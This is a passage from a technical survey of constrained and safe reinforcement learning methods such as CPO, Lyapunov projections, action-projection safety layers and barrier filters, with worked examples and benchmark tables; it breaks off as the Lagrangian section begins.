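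Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. A learned model predicts the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and CPO adds that probability to the safety cost, so the cost rises before the agent reaches the unsafe state. To estimate $b$ for the simulated four-legged robot and humanoid, they had to give later costs less weight when estimating the cost advantages. Otherwise the estimated gradient was much too large and the algorithm took unsafe steps, presumably because a small correction then looked sufficient.

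### From Lyapunov limits to the same constraint

In the Lyapunov method, each state has its own limit. The new policy's average $Q_L$ may exceed the baseline's by at most the slack $\epsilon(s)$. Parameter projection, or θ-projection, begins by approximating this limit with a straight line around the baseline's parameters $\theta_B$:

$$(\theta-\theta_B)^\top\,\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q_L(s,a)\big]\Big|_{\theta_B}\le\epsilon(s)\quad\text{for every }s$$

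Chow and colleagues then replace these infinitely many limits with a single one by averaging both sides over $M$ sampled states $s_i$.

Now let the slack be constant, $\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(d_0-D(\pi_B)\big)$. Adding $\epsilon$ to the cost of every step adds $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to the discounted total, so

$$Q_L(s,a)=Q_d(s,a)+\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The extra term is the same for all actions and drops out of the gradient. Write $\bar g_d$ for the average of $\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[Q_d(s_i,a)]$ over the sampled states. The averaged limit becomes

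$$(\theta-\theta_B)^\top\bar g_d\le(1-\gamma)\big(d_0-D(\pi_B)\big)$$

Dividing by $1-\gamma$ and moving the current cost to the left gives

$$D(\pi_B)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}(\theta-\theta_B)^\top\bar g_d\le d_0$$

This is CPO's constraint $c+b^\top x\le0$, with $b=\bar g_d/(1-\gamma)$. With a budget of 5, a current cost of 3 and $\gamma=0.99$, an average rise in $Q_d$ of 0.02 per state corresponds to a rise of 2 in the total cost. Chow and colleagues conclude that CPO without its line search is a special case of their method.

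The Lyapunov safety proof no longer applies when the limit is averaged over states, because it requires the limit to hold in every state. Safety again depends on the new policy visiting roughly the same states as the old one.

However, averaging also removes much of the method's excessive caution. With slack of 0.002 on each of the corridor's 100 steps, the separate limits allow the robot to enter the hall with a probability of only about 0.002. Entering with probability $p$ raises the expected cost by $p$ in one of the 100 states, so the average rise is $p/100$. The averaged limit therefore allows a probability of 0.2, the same as under the best possible policy.

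### On-policy and off-policy versions

Where CPO caps the KL divergence, Chow and colleagues subtract a penalty, $\tfrac\beta2x^\top Hx$, from the objective. The best step is then

$$x=\frac1\beta H^{-1}(g-\lambda b),\qquad \lambda=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{g^\top H^{-1}b+\beta c}{b^\top H^{-1}b}\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ is now the price on safety cost. In the two-parameter example with $\beta=5$, the price is 3 and the step is $(0.6,\,0.2)$. Of all the steps that satisfy the limit, this is the closest to the unconstrained step $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which is why the method counts as a projection.

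SPPO, the on-policy version, builds on PPO. It estimates the return and the safety cost from the current policy's runs and makes an action more likely if its $Q-\lambda Q_d$ is high. Chow and colleagues used SPPO as a stand-in for CPO in their experiments, so they did not test the original CPO with its line search.

SDDPG, the off-policy version, builds on DDPG and trains both critics on a replay buffer. The actor shifts each action in the direction that increases $Q-\lambda Q_d$. Reusing old data can save the robot a lot of driving. CPO's experiments used 50,000 to 100,000 steps of fresh data for every update, and at ten steps a second the office robot would need almost an hour and a half to gather 50,000. But the states in a replay buffer come from earlier policies, so an average over them may misjudge the current policy's cost. Chow and colleagues found that in most of their experiments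 the DDPG versions learned faster and the PPO versions kept to the budget better.

(The printed pseudo-code for θ-projection uses the return critic in one place where the formula needs the safety critic. It also ends with a safety layer, which belongs to their other method, action projection.)

### Recovery steps and safety margins

Chow and colleagues add a safeguard for policies that exceed the budget despite the constraint. As soon as the current policy is over the limit, the algorithm stops pursuing reward and lowers the safety cost directly:

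$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha_{sg}\,\nabla_\theta D(\pi_\theta)\big|_{\theta_k}$$

If the step size $\alpha_{sg}$ is much larger than the usual one, the policy recovers quickly but may become too cautious. With several budgets, the update lowers the cost that exceeds its limit by the most. The safeguard starts earlier than CPO's recovery step, which is used only when no step in the trust region can restore safety. In their experiments, Chow and colleagues chose whether to use the safeguard as part of their search over settings.

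As another precaution, the algorithm might aim for less than the full budget, such as 4.5 when the budget is 5. How much this helps depends on the critic's error. In the earlier example, where the safety critic estimated a true cost of 4.5 as 3, the next policy could cost 6.5. With a target of 4.5, it could still cost 6. Keeping the cost within the budget would require a target of 3.5, a margin of 30%.

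Recovery steps may account for much of these methods' success. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, compared CPO and SDDPG with a crude baseline called BACKTRACK, which puts no safety constraint on the update. BACKTRACK maximises return whenever the last policy was safe and minimises safety cost whenever it was not. They reimplemented the action-projection variant of SDDPG because the original code was unavailable.

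The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The table averages the results over the eight tasks with the two simpler robots, Point and Car:

| Method | Policies over the limit during training | Final return, relative to unconstrained PPO |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 55% | 21% |
| SDDPG (action projection) | 49% | 30% |
| BACKTRACK | 68% | 45% |
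| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 53% | 47% |
| LBPO | 6% | 38% |

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that recovery alone can explain how CPO and SDDPG perform. That seems too strong, since CPO had fewer unsafe policies than BACKTRACK on seven of the eight tasks. But BACKTRACK earned more than twice CPO's return on average, so the constrained update gave up a lot of return for a modest gain in safety. The percentages of unsafe policies also don't show how large the violations were. A method that stays right at the safety limit will be slightly over it about half the time.

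### Staying away from the limit

LBPO, the method that Sikchi and colleagues propose, keeps the separate Lyapunov limits but turns them into a penalty that grows as the policy approaches them. For a deterministic policy, the penalty in each state is

$$-\kappa\,\log\Big(\epsilon-\big[Q_d(s,\pi_\theta(s))-Q_d(s,\pi_B(s))\big]\Big)$$

The penalty becomes infinite when the rise in safety cost uses up the slack $\epsilon$. The algorithm uses only the penalty's slope at the current policy, which is $\kappa/\epsilon$ times the slope of $Q_d$, so $\kappa/\epsilon$ is in effect the weight on safety cost. With $\kappa=0.005$, the value that worked best in most tasks, this weight rises from 0.25 to 2.5 as the slack shrinks from 0.02 to 0.002. The policy therefore tends to settle below the limit, whereas CPO goes up to the limit whenever that raises the return.

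This explains the low figure in the table and also makes LBPO less sensitive to errors in the critic. In a small test problem with runs of ten steps, CPO and SDDPG violated the limit far more often as the number of samples for the safety critic fell, while LBPO was more robust. LBPO needs a safe policy to start from, because the logarithm is undefined without positive slack. Sikchi and colleagues obtained one by first training on safety cost alone. On one task, PointGoal2, that training found no safe policy, and 34% of LBPO's policies exceeded the limit. None of LBPO's policies exceeded the limit on the four tasks with Doggo, a four-legged robot, but this is weak evidence that it works well, because no safe method earned more than 8% of PPO's return on those tasks.

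### Splitting the update into two steps

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) introduces PCPO, which splits CPO's update into two steps. PCPO first takes an ordinary TRPO step towards higher return, then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint. In the two-parameter example, it steps to $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and then back to $(0.6,\,0.2)$, as SPPO does. The gain is 2.6, compared with CPO's 3.74, because PCPO doesn't use the rest of the trust region to move along the limit.

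PCPO has an advantage when the policy is far over the budget. With an excess of 1.5, it ends at $(0.6,\,-1.5)$, which removes the whole excess at once, so it needs no separate recovery step. It can do this because only the first of its two steps has a trust region, as the formulas in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) show. The combined step in this example has a length of 1.6, so it leaves the region where the estimates are supposed to be reliable.

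Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, also use two steps but divide the work differently. Their method, FOCOPS, deals with return and safety together in the first step. It works out the best new policy within the budget and the trust region, without requiring that the network can represent it:

$$\pi^*(a|s)\propto\pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\Big(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\nu A_d^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\tau}\Big)$$

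FOCOPS then trains the network to match $\pi^*$ as closely as possible. The formula for $\pi^*$ resembles the shortcut for the Lyapunov linear program, but uses one multiplier $\nu$ for all states. FOCOPS needs only ordinary gradient steps, so it avoids CPO's linear and quadratic approximations and the calculations with $H^{-1}$. It skips states in which the policy has already moved too far.

In practice, FOCOPS keeps $\tau$ fixed and doesn't solve for $\nu$ exactly. Like a Lagrangian method, it raises $\nu$ when the last policy exceeded the constraint limit and lowers it otherwise, so $\nu$ can lag behind its exact value. CPO was designed to avoid this lag.

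Zhang and colleagues tested it on six simulated robots with a speed limit, set at half the speed of an unconstrained PPO agent. These are averages over ten runs, with the safety cost in brackets:

| Robot | Cost limit | CPO return | FOCOPS return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 1,406.0 (100.25) | 1,830.0 (102.75) |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1,470.8 (150.05) | 1,612.2 (152.36) |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 1,167.1 (80.39) | 1,953.4 (81.84) |
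| Humanoid | 20.14 | 3,952.7 (15.83) | 4,529.7 (18.63) |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 20.31 (23.88) | 31.94 (25.29) |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 1,040.0 (78.12) | 2,485.9 (81.27) |

FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on all six tasks, although it was slightly over the limit on HalfCheetah and 3% over on Swimmer. On Humanoid, both methods stayed within the limit and FOCOPS earned 15% more. CPO stayed about a fifth below the limit there, which may explain some of the difference.

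### Scaling the correction to the slope

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) starts from a Lagrangian method and tries to bring the policy back within the constraint limit faster. If the estimated excess over the limit is $e$ and its gradient is $b$, the shortest step back to the limit is $-(e/\|b\|^2)\,b$. An excess of 2 needs a step of length 0.2 where the slope $\|b\|$ is 10, and a step of length 2 where the slope is 1. An ordinary Lagrangian method uses the same multiplier in both places, so it may overshoot on the steep slope and recover slowly on the gentle one.

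CSPO adds a temporary surcharge to the price while the policy is over the budget:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,e)}{\|b\|^2}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and an excess of 2, the extra penalty is 0.01 on the steep slope and 1 on the gentle one. It disappears once the policy is within the budget, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives PPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

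Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later collection of simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs each. The table gives the return on two of the tasks, with the safety cost in brackets:

| Method | Humanoid | PointGoal |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,213 (18.3) | 22.6 (26.9) |
| PCPO | 4,706 (14.7) | 19.8 (27.1) |
| FOCOPS | 5,296 (26.7) | 15.6 (30.8) |
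| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 6,415 (25.5) | 21.8 (22.0) |
| CSPO | 6,497 (18.0) | 23.8 (23.7) |

CSPO had the highest return within the limit on all four navigation tasks, including PointGoal. Its lead over the plain Lagrangian method is small, and the confidence intervals overlap on both tasks in the table. FOCOPS did better on HalfCheetah, with 2,871 against CSPO's 2,008.

The older methods rank differently here than in their own papers. FOCOPS does worse than CPO on both tasks and exceeds the limit, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on Humanoid. PCPO gets less reward than CPO on both tasks, which fits the example above and Zhang and colleagues' remark that PCPO does not consistently beat CPO.

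CSPO depends on a good estimate of $b$, and Belouadah and colleagues warn that the estimate may be noisy when safety costs are rare. CSPO is also slow by design on steep slopes. On Humanoid, it took an average of 6.2 rounds of training to get back within the budget where the slope was steep, and 2.3 where it was gentle.

### Improving return and safety in the same step

CPO raises safety cost whenever the budget allows it and the return benefits. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, instead look for steps that raise the return and lower the risk together. Their method, CCPO, replaces the total safety cost with a risk score between 0 and 1:

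$$F(s)=u(s)+\gamma\,(1-u(s))\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s')\big]$$

Here $u(s)$ measures how unsafe the current state is. If every violation has $u=1$ and the robot is certain to have its first violation in $N$ steps, the score is $\gamma^N$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the score is 0.90 if that violation is 10 steps away and 0.37 if it is 100 steps away. The score is zero only if the policy never leaves the safe states.

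Let $g$ be the direction that raises the return and $h$ the direction that lowers the risk. If they conflict, meaning that $g^\top h<0$, CCPO removes from each the part that works against the other:

$$g^+=g-\frac{g^\top h}{\|h\|^2}\,h,\qquad h^+=h-\frac{g^\top h}{\|g\|^2}\,g$$

It then adds the two with positive weights, chosen so that both contribute equally. With $g=(3,4)$ as before and $h=(0,-1)$, this gives $g^+=(3,\,0)$ and $h^+=(0.48,\,-0.36)$. The weights are 1/6 and 5/6, so the combined direction is $(0.9,\,-0.3)$. A small step in this direction raises the return and lowers the risk, while CPO's step of $(0.98,\,0.2)$ uses up the rest of the budget.

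Hao and colleagues prove that each such update improves both quantities if the step is small enough and the two directions aren't exactly opposite. The proof assumes exact gradients, but an algorithm that learns from samples has only estimates. With a further assumption about the shape of the risk function, they also prove that the policy gets close to the lowest attainable risk in a finite number of updates. A CMDP has a different goal, since it allows risk up to a set limit.

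In a simulated emergency-braking problem, CCPO and CPO both stopped the car in time from all 15 starting states. CCPO's driving cost was 1.05% above the optimum on average, and CPO's was 39.44% above it. Three other constrained methods, including PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, failed to stop in time from at least one starting state.

On four Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each, the share of episodes with a violation and the return were:

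| Task | CCPO | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.9%, 23.7 | 50.2%, 22.4 | 61.8%, 9.2 |
| CarGoal | 0.5%, 28.6 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 62.4%, 13.1 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 7.8%, 9.9 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.5%, 13.9 | 26.1%, 17.7 | 8.1%, 1.9 |

CPO steers the average cost towards its limit, so many individual episodes will exceed it even when the algorithm works as intended. Comparing violation rates therefore favours a method that minimises risk. This less easily explains the difference in returns, which were also higher for CCPO than for CPO on PointGoal and far higher on CarGoal. But CPO's return on CarGoal was 26.7 in Belouadah and colleagues' comparison and 12.7 in this one, so differences in code and settings can matter as much as the choice of method.

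## Correcting each action before it is taken

Parameter projection restricts the policy as a whole, so the office robot can still drive too fast past a particular desk. Action projection adds a safety layer as the policy's final stage. This layer replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies an approximate safety limit. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues built such a layer for limits on the next step. Chow and colleagues (2019) extended it to a budget for the whole run.

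### A safety layer for the next step

Dalal and colleagues were interested in systems such as data-centre cooling, where a temperature must stay below a threshold at every step, even during training. They call such a quantity a safety signal. In a physical system the signal usually changes smoothly, so they approximate its next value by a linear function of the action:

$$\bar c(s')\approx\bar c(s)+g(s)^\top a$$

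Here $\bar c(s)$ is the current signal, and a neural network computes $g(s)$, the signal's sensitivity to each component of the action. Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and ten hidden units were enough. Because the model only predicts one step ahead, the training data can come from any controller, including one with undocumented rules.

If the policy proposes $\mu(s)$ and the signal's limit is $C$, the layer makes the smallest change that keeps the predicted signal within the limit:

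$$\min_a\;\tfrac12\|a-\mu(s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c(s)+g(s)^\top a\le C$$

The solution is a formula:

$$a^*=\mu(s)-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\bar c(s)+g(s)^\top\mu(s)-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\Big)$$

Suppose a data centre is at 24 °C with a limit of 25 °C, and each unit of the action adds 2 °C. A proposed action of 0.8 would raise the temperature to 25.6 °C, which is 0.6 °C over the limit. The multiplier is $0.6/4=0.15$, so the layer lowers the action by $0.15\times2=0.3$ to 0.5, which brings the predicted temperature down to 25 °C.

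The same formula works with several limits as long as only one binds at a time. Dalal and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for obstacle avoidance because usually only one obstacle is closest, and corners caused no trouble in their tests. They had first tried a more flexible network that took both the state and the action as inputs, and had corrected each action by gradient descent. That also produced safe actions, but it was slow, needed careful tuning and could stop at a local optimum.

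They tested the layer with DDPG on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent steers a ball towards a moving target inside a line segment or a cube. In the other two, it fires a spaceship's thrusters to reach a target without touching the walls. An episode ends as soon as the agent violates a limit. With the safety layer, none of the ten runs on any task had a violation in the evaluation episodes that followed each training episode. DDPG with a penalty for approaching the walls had many violations with all six penalty margins they tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the version with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

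The count of zero violations excludes the random episodes used to train the model, some of which could end in a violation. Dalal and colleagues note that in a real plant a cautious backup controller would take over at that point. The layer also started correcting actions at a distance of 0.1 from the true boundary for the ball and 0.05 for the spaceship, whose corridor was 1 wide. It needs this margin because a single action cannot stop a moving spaceship.

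Accurate predictions didn't guarantee good corrections either. When the random episodes repeated one action throughout, the model's predictions were more accurate than when the action changed at every step, but the safety layer worked less well. The layer depends on the model's slope with respect to the action, and the model needs varied actions to learn that slope.

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a one-step correction may not be enough when actions have long-term effects. For example, when the office robot turns into the crowded hall, the next tenth of a second is safe, but the collision comes later.

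### From one step to a budget for the whole run

Chow and colleagues replace the next-step signal with the Lyapunov action-value $Q_L$, which covers the rest of the run. For a policy with one action per state, $Q_L$ may exceed its value at the baseline action $\pi_B(s)$ by at most the slack $\epsilon(s)$. To get a closed-form correction, they approximate this rise by a straight line around the baseline action:

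$$(a-\pi_B(s))^\top g_L(s)\le\epsilon(s),\qquad g_L(s)=\nabla_aQ_L(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_B(s)}$$

When the slack is constant, $g_L$ is the gradient of the safety critic with respect to the action. The method therefore doesn't need a separate model of the next step, but it needs a baseline policy that stays within the budget.

Their layer can also pull the action towards the baseline. With a mixing parameter $\eta$ between 0 and 1, it solves

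$$\min_a\;\frac{1-\eta}{2}\|a-\pi_\theta(s)\|^2+\frac{\eta}{2}\|a-\pi_B(s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad(a-\pi_B(s))^\top g_L(s)\le\epsilon(s)$$

To solve this, add the limit to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero:

$$(1-\eta)(a-\pi_\theta)+\eta(a-\pi_B)+\lambda g_L=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a=(1-\eta)\pi_\theta+\eta\,\pi_B-\lambda g_L$$

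If the limit binds, then $(a-\pi_B)^\top g_L=\epsilon$. Substituting the expression for $a$ gives

$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{(1-\eta)\,g_L^\top(\pi_\theta-\pi_B)-\epsilon}{g_L^\top g_L}\Big)$$

Suppose the baseline sets the robot's left and right wheel speeds to $(0.2,\,0)$ and the new policy proposes $(0.8,\,0.5)$. The gradient is $(2,\,1)$, the slack is 0.5 and $\eta=0$. The proposal differs from the baseline by $(0.6,\,0.5)$, so the estimated cost rises by $2\times0.6+1\times0.5=1.7$, which is 1.2 too much. The multiplier is $1.2/5=0.24$, and the corrected action is

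$$(0.8,\,0.5)-0.24\,(2,\,1)=(0.32,\,0.26)$$

This differs from the baseline by $(0.12,\,0.26)$ and raises the estimated cost by $0.24+0.26=0.5$, which equals the slack. The left wheel slows twice as much as the right because its speed has twice the effect on safety cost.

Chow and colleagues call the DDPG version of this method SDDPG-a and the PPO version SPPO-a. Both apply a separate limit in every state, which parameter projection had replaced with an average across states. The Lyapunov safety proof would therefore apply again if the critic and the linear approximation were exact.

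### Training through the layer

The correction consists of multiplications, additions and a maximum with zero. Like a ReLU, it has a derivative everywhere except where the limit starts to bind. An algorithm can therefore treat the layer as part of the policy network and train the whole with an ordinary policy-gradient method. CPO doesn't allow this, because its update involves a line search and conjugate-gradient iterations.

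While the limit binds, a small change in the proposed action changes the corrected action by the matrix

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial\pi_\theta}=(1-\eta)\Big(I-\frac{g_Lg_L^\top}{g_L^\top g_L}\Big)$$

Suppose that the return critic's gradient at the corrected action is $(3,\,1)$, so more speed on either wheel would raise the return. With the gradient and $\eta$ from the example, multiplying by the matrix gives $(0.2,\,-0.4)$. This direction leaves the estimated safety cost unchanged, since $2\times0.2-0.4=0$. The actor learns to speed up the left wheel and slow down the right, which raises the return without using more of the budget. (The printed pseudo-code for action projection shows no such matrix, so it doesn't settle whether the experiments included it.)

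Chow and colleagues say that action projection often leads to less conservative updates than parameter projection. This could be because parameter projection can hold back an update that is harmless in empty corridors if it adds risk beside desks. With action projection, the parameters can change freely, and the safety layer slows the robot only where the limit binds.

But the separate limits can also make the layer more conservative. If the slack is spread evenly, a layer with the exact $Q_L$ would never let the robot through the doorway to the crowded hall, while the averaged limit allowed it through on one trip in five. Which effect is larger depends on the task.

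### Where the correction goes wrong

The straight line is accurate only near the baseline action. Suppose the true rise in cost also includes three times the squared change in each wheel speed. The corrected action $(0.32,\,0.26)$ then raises the cost by 0.75 instead of 0.5. Setting $\eta=0.5$ moves the corrected action closer to the baseline, to $(0.36,\,0.18)$, and reduces the true rise to 0.67. But the layer then moves every proposal halfway to the baseline, including those that were already safe.

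A flat gradient is more dangerous. If the baseline leaves the robot standing a metre from a chair, a slightly higher speed does not change the risk, so the gradient is close to zero and the layer allows any speed, including one at which the robot hits the chair.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a layer that linearises around the proposed action instead. In one version, a safety critic evaluates the next state predicted by a model of the robot, and errors in this model can push the corrections in the wrong direction. In another, the critic takes the action as a direct input, which makes it less sensitive to such errors.

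Every version also depends on the critic's gradient being correct. If the gradient in the example were $(1,\,2)$ instead of the true $(2,\,1)$, the layer would choose $(0.58,\,0.06)$. The estimated rise in cost would be 0.5, but the true rise would be 0.82, even if the cost were exactly linear.

The formula also ignores the range of the motors. Suppose the wheels cannot turn backwards, the policy proposes $(0.1,\,1)$ and the slack is 0.02. With the true gradient, the layer returns about $(-0.21,\,0.84)$. Raising the left wheel's speed to zero makes the action possible, but the estimated cost then rises by more than the slack. The best action within both limits is $(0,\,0.42)$. To find it, the layer has to add the motor range to its constraints and solve a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear limits.

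When there are several safety budgets, correcting an action to meet one can break another. Chow and colleagues suggest using a quadratic-program solver inside the network, so that training can still pass gradients through it. Dalal and colleagues mention trying every combination of binding limits as another option, which is practical only if few can bind at once.

There may be no action that satisfies all the limits. *FAITH* (2026) handles this with a second network that learns the correction. The system adds this network's output to the proposed action and clips the sum to the motors' range. Training penalises unsafe actions and large corrections, and gradually increases the weight on safety. The system always returns an action and doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step, but the network's training error can leave that action outside the learned limit.

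Chow and colleagues derive the layer for policies with one action per state, so random policies raise a different problem. Their experiments used Gaussian policies with a fixed variance and left learned variance to future work, although an appendix lists networks for both the mean and the log-variance. For a quadratic $Q_L$, the effect of the spread cancels out of the limit if the new policy and the baseline have the same covariance, but a learned variance can change between updates. With the curved cost from above, widening the spread of each wheel speed from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise the average cost by 0.48, almost the entire slack of 0.5, and a layer that corrects only the mean would not account for this increase.

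### In the policy or in the environment

An algorithm can also leave the correction out of the policy and treat it as part of the environment. The robot then learns the results of proposing an action without calculating how the layer changes that action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare the two designs for limits that must hold at every step. They assume that the safe actions in each state form a convex set, so each proposed action has exactly one nearest safe action.

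Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best attainable return is the same in both designs. For some algorithms with random policies, the training updates are also identical. One is advantage actor-critic (A2C), whose critic estimates the value of states instead of actions. They do not extend this analysis to PPO. With deterministic policies, the designs learn differently because of a problem they call action aliasing.

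Aliasing means that the layer turns many different proposals into the same action. In the wheel-speed example, $(0.8,\,0.5)$ and $(1.0,\,0.6)$ both become $(0.32,\,0.26)$, since they differ only along the gradient $(2,\,1)$. The robot's movement and reward are the same in both cases, so neither indicates that the first proposal was closer to being safe.

If the correction is treated as part of the environment, a perfect critic would assign the same value to both proposals. Its gradient along the line between them would be zero, so it would not push the actor back towards the safe set. A real critic is imperfect and may still have some slope there, which can help. If the correction is treated as part of the policy, the gradient along $g_L$ is always lost, because the matrix used to train through the layer removes any change in that direction. At a corner where two limits bind in a two-dimensional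 action space, the gradient vanishes in both directions and the actor can get stuck.

Markgraf and colleagues compare three remedies:

- For a correction in the environment, subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight times the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions.
- For a correction in the policy, add the same squared distance directly to the actor's training loss. This draws proposals towards the edge of the safe set but not into its interior.
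- Train a separate penalty critic to predict the total of all future penalties, and use its gradient alongside that of the return critic. This remedy is also for corrections in the policy, and it can draw proposals into the interior.

They tested the designs with TD3 on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor drone, steering a point around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained seven agents per design. The table gives mean returns, where higher is better, and shows each remedy at the best of four weights:

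| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, correcting in the policy did much worse on every task except the pendulum, partly because some runs never converged. With the better of its two remedies, it matched or beat correction in the environment. However, the best weight was chosen afterwards, which favours the remedies, and returns varied widely between runs.

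The penalty also made the agent rely less on corrections. On the quadrotor task, the largest penalty weight reduced the average number of corrections from 194 to 46. But a penalty hurts performance when the best route passes close to danger. For A2C on the navigation task, the largest weight lowered the mean return from −19 to −56.

Correcting actions in the policy took 3.6 to 12 times as much computing time because Markgraf and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and had to differentiate through its solution. When there is only one limit, the closed form of Chow and colleagues would avoid most of the extra computing time, but not aliasing, which comes from the projection itself.

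Markgraf and colleagues saw no convergence problems when the correction was treated as part of the environment, but *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this design can stop learning. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the learned value varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned normally. No runs stalled once the researchers added a penalty on corrections and trained the critic on the proposed actions.

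### Barrier filters and jerky control

Control engineers often define the safe set with a barrier function $h(s)$, which is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A barrier filter changes an action as little as necessary to satisfy

$$h(s')\ge(1-\rho)\,h(s)$$

where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. If this holds at every step, a system that starts in a safe state stays safe. Let $h$ be the robot's distance from a wall in metres, and let $\rho=0.2$. At a distance of 1 metre, the next step may take the robot no closer than 0.8 metres, and from there no closer than 0.64, so it slows down as it approaches. With $\rho=1$, the condition only requires the next state to be safe, which is the limit that Dalal and colleagues use. A smaller $\rho$ gives a moving robot more time to brake.

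Kushwaha and Biron list two open problems for such filters when they enforce hard limits. Sometimes no action satisfies the condition, and sometimes the system deadlocks. For example, a robot heading straight for a chair might stop in front of it and stay there, because the policy keeps outputting forward motion and the filter keeps cancelling it.

Filters can also make control jerky. Near a limit, the filter may brake hard on one step and leave the next action alone, so the policy speeds up again. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that a policy trained without regard to the filter may keep triggering it by attempting unsafe actions. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) points out that this rapid switching, known as chattering, can overheat components and wear out gearboxes on a real robot.

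Training the policy with the filter in place can reduce chattering, and penalising corrections further discourages actions that trigger the filter. Changing the filter can also help. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, attribute chattering to filters that minimise only the immediate correction. Their filter accounts for corrections over several future steps, and it reduced chattering more than fourfold in experiments with a small Crazyflie drone.

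Smoothing can reduce safety if it delays the response. *The Space-Time Transform* gives the barrier filter a memory of past states. One version chattered over 99% less than another barrier filter, and both were safe in 100% of trials. A version with a longer initial delay braked later and was safe in only 92% of trials. When the measurements were smoothed before they reached an ordinary filter, the filter could no longer control the system and the safety rate was zero.

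Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, take the barrier out of the final stage and use it to train the actor. Their method, BLAC, builds on SAC. For states from the replay buffer, it predicts the next state $\hat s'$ under the current policy and measures how far the prediction falls short of the barrier condition:

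$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\,(1-\rho)\,h(s)-h(\hat s')\big)\big]=0$$

The actor then maximises return minus two penalties: this average shortfall times a multiplier, and its square times a growing weight. The aim is a policy whose own actions are safe and need no abrupt correction. As with parameter projection, however, constraining an average over sampled states doesn't guarantee that the limit holds in each state.

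BLAC also has a Lyapunov condition, but unlike the one used by Chow and colleagues, it pushes the system towards a target state instead of limiting safety cost. It requires the expected future distance from the target to shrink. This can conflict with BLAC's safety condition, for example when an obstacle blocks the direct way to the target. BLAC then switches to a backup controller, which solves a quadratic program and prioritises safety. This controller is again a filter, so BLAC can still change its behaviour abruptly in difficult situations.

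Zhao and colleagues tested BLAC on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a target around obstacles, and on the fourth car in a line of five. Over ten runs, BLAC earned more reward with far fewer violations than CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. But BLAC used a partial model of the dynamics and predesigned barrier functions, which the other methods did not. The experiments measured only reward and violations, and none of the competing methods was a filter, so the results don't show whether BLAC produces smoother control than a filter.

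## Actor-critic methods that put a price on safety cost

The Lagrangian method multiplies safety cost by a number $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the reward. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm then trains the policy on this modified reward, with no change to its update rule or to the actions the policy chooses. During training, $\lambda$ rises when the policy's safety cost is over the budget and falls when it is under. The method is easy to add to PPO, DDPG or SAC, which explains much of its popularity. Its drawback is that $\lambda$ rises only after the policy has exceeded the budget.

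### Two updates on different time scales

The method starts from a saddle-point problem:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(D(\pi)-d_0\big)$$

If a policy is over the budget, the inner minimum is minus infinity, because $\lambda$ can grow without limit. The best policy therefore has to stay within the budget. In practice, algorithms work in the opposite order. They improve the policy for the current price and then adjust the price:

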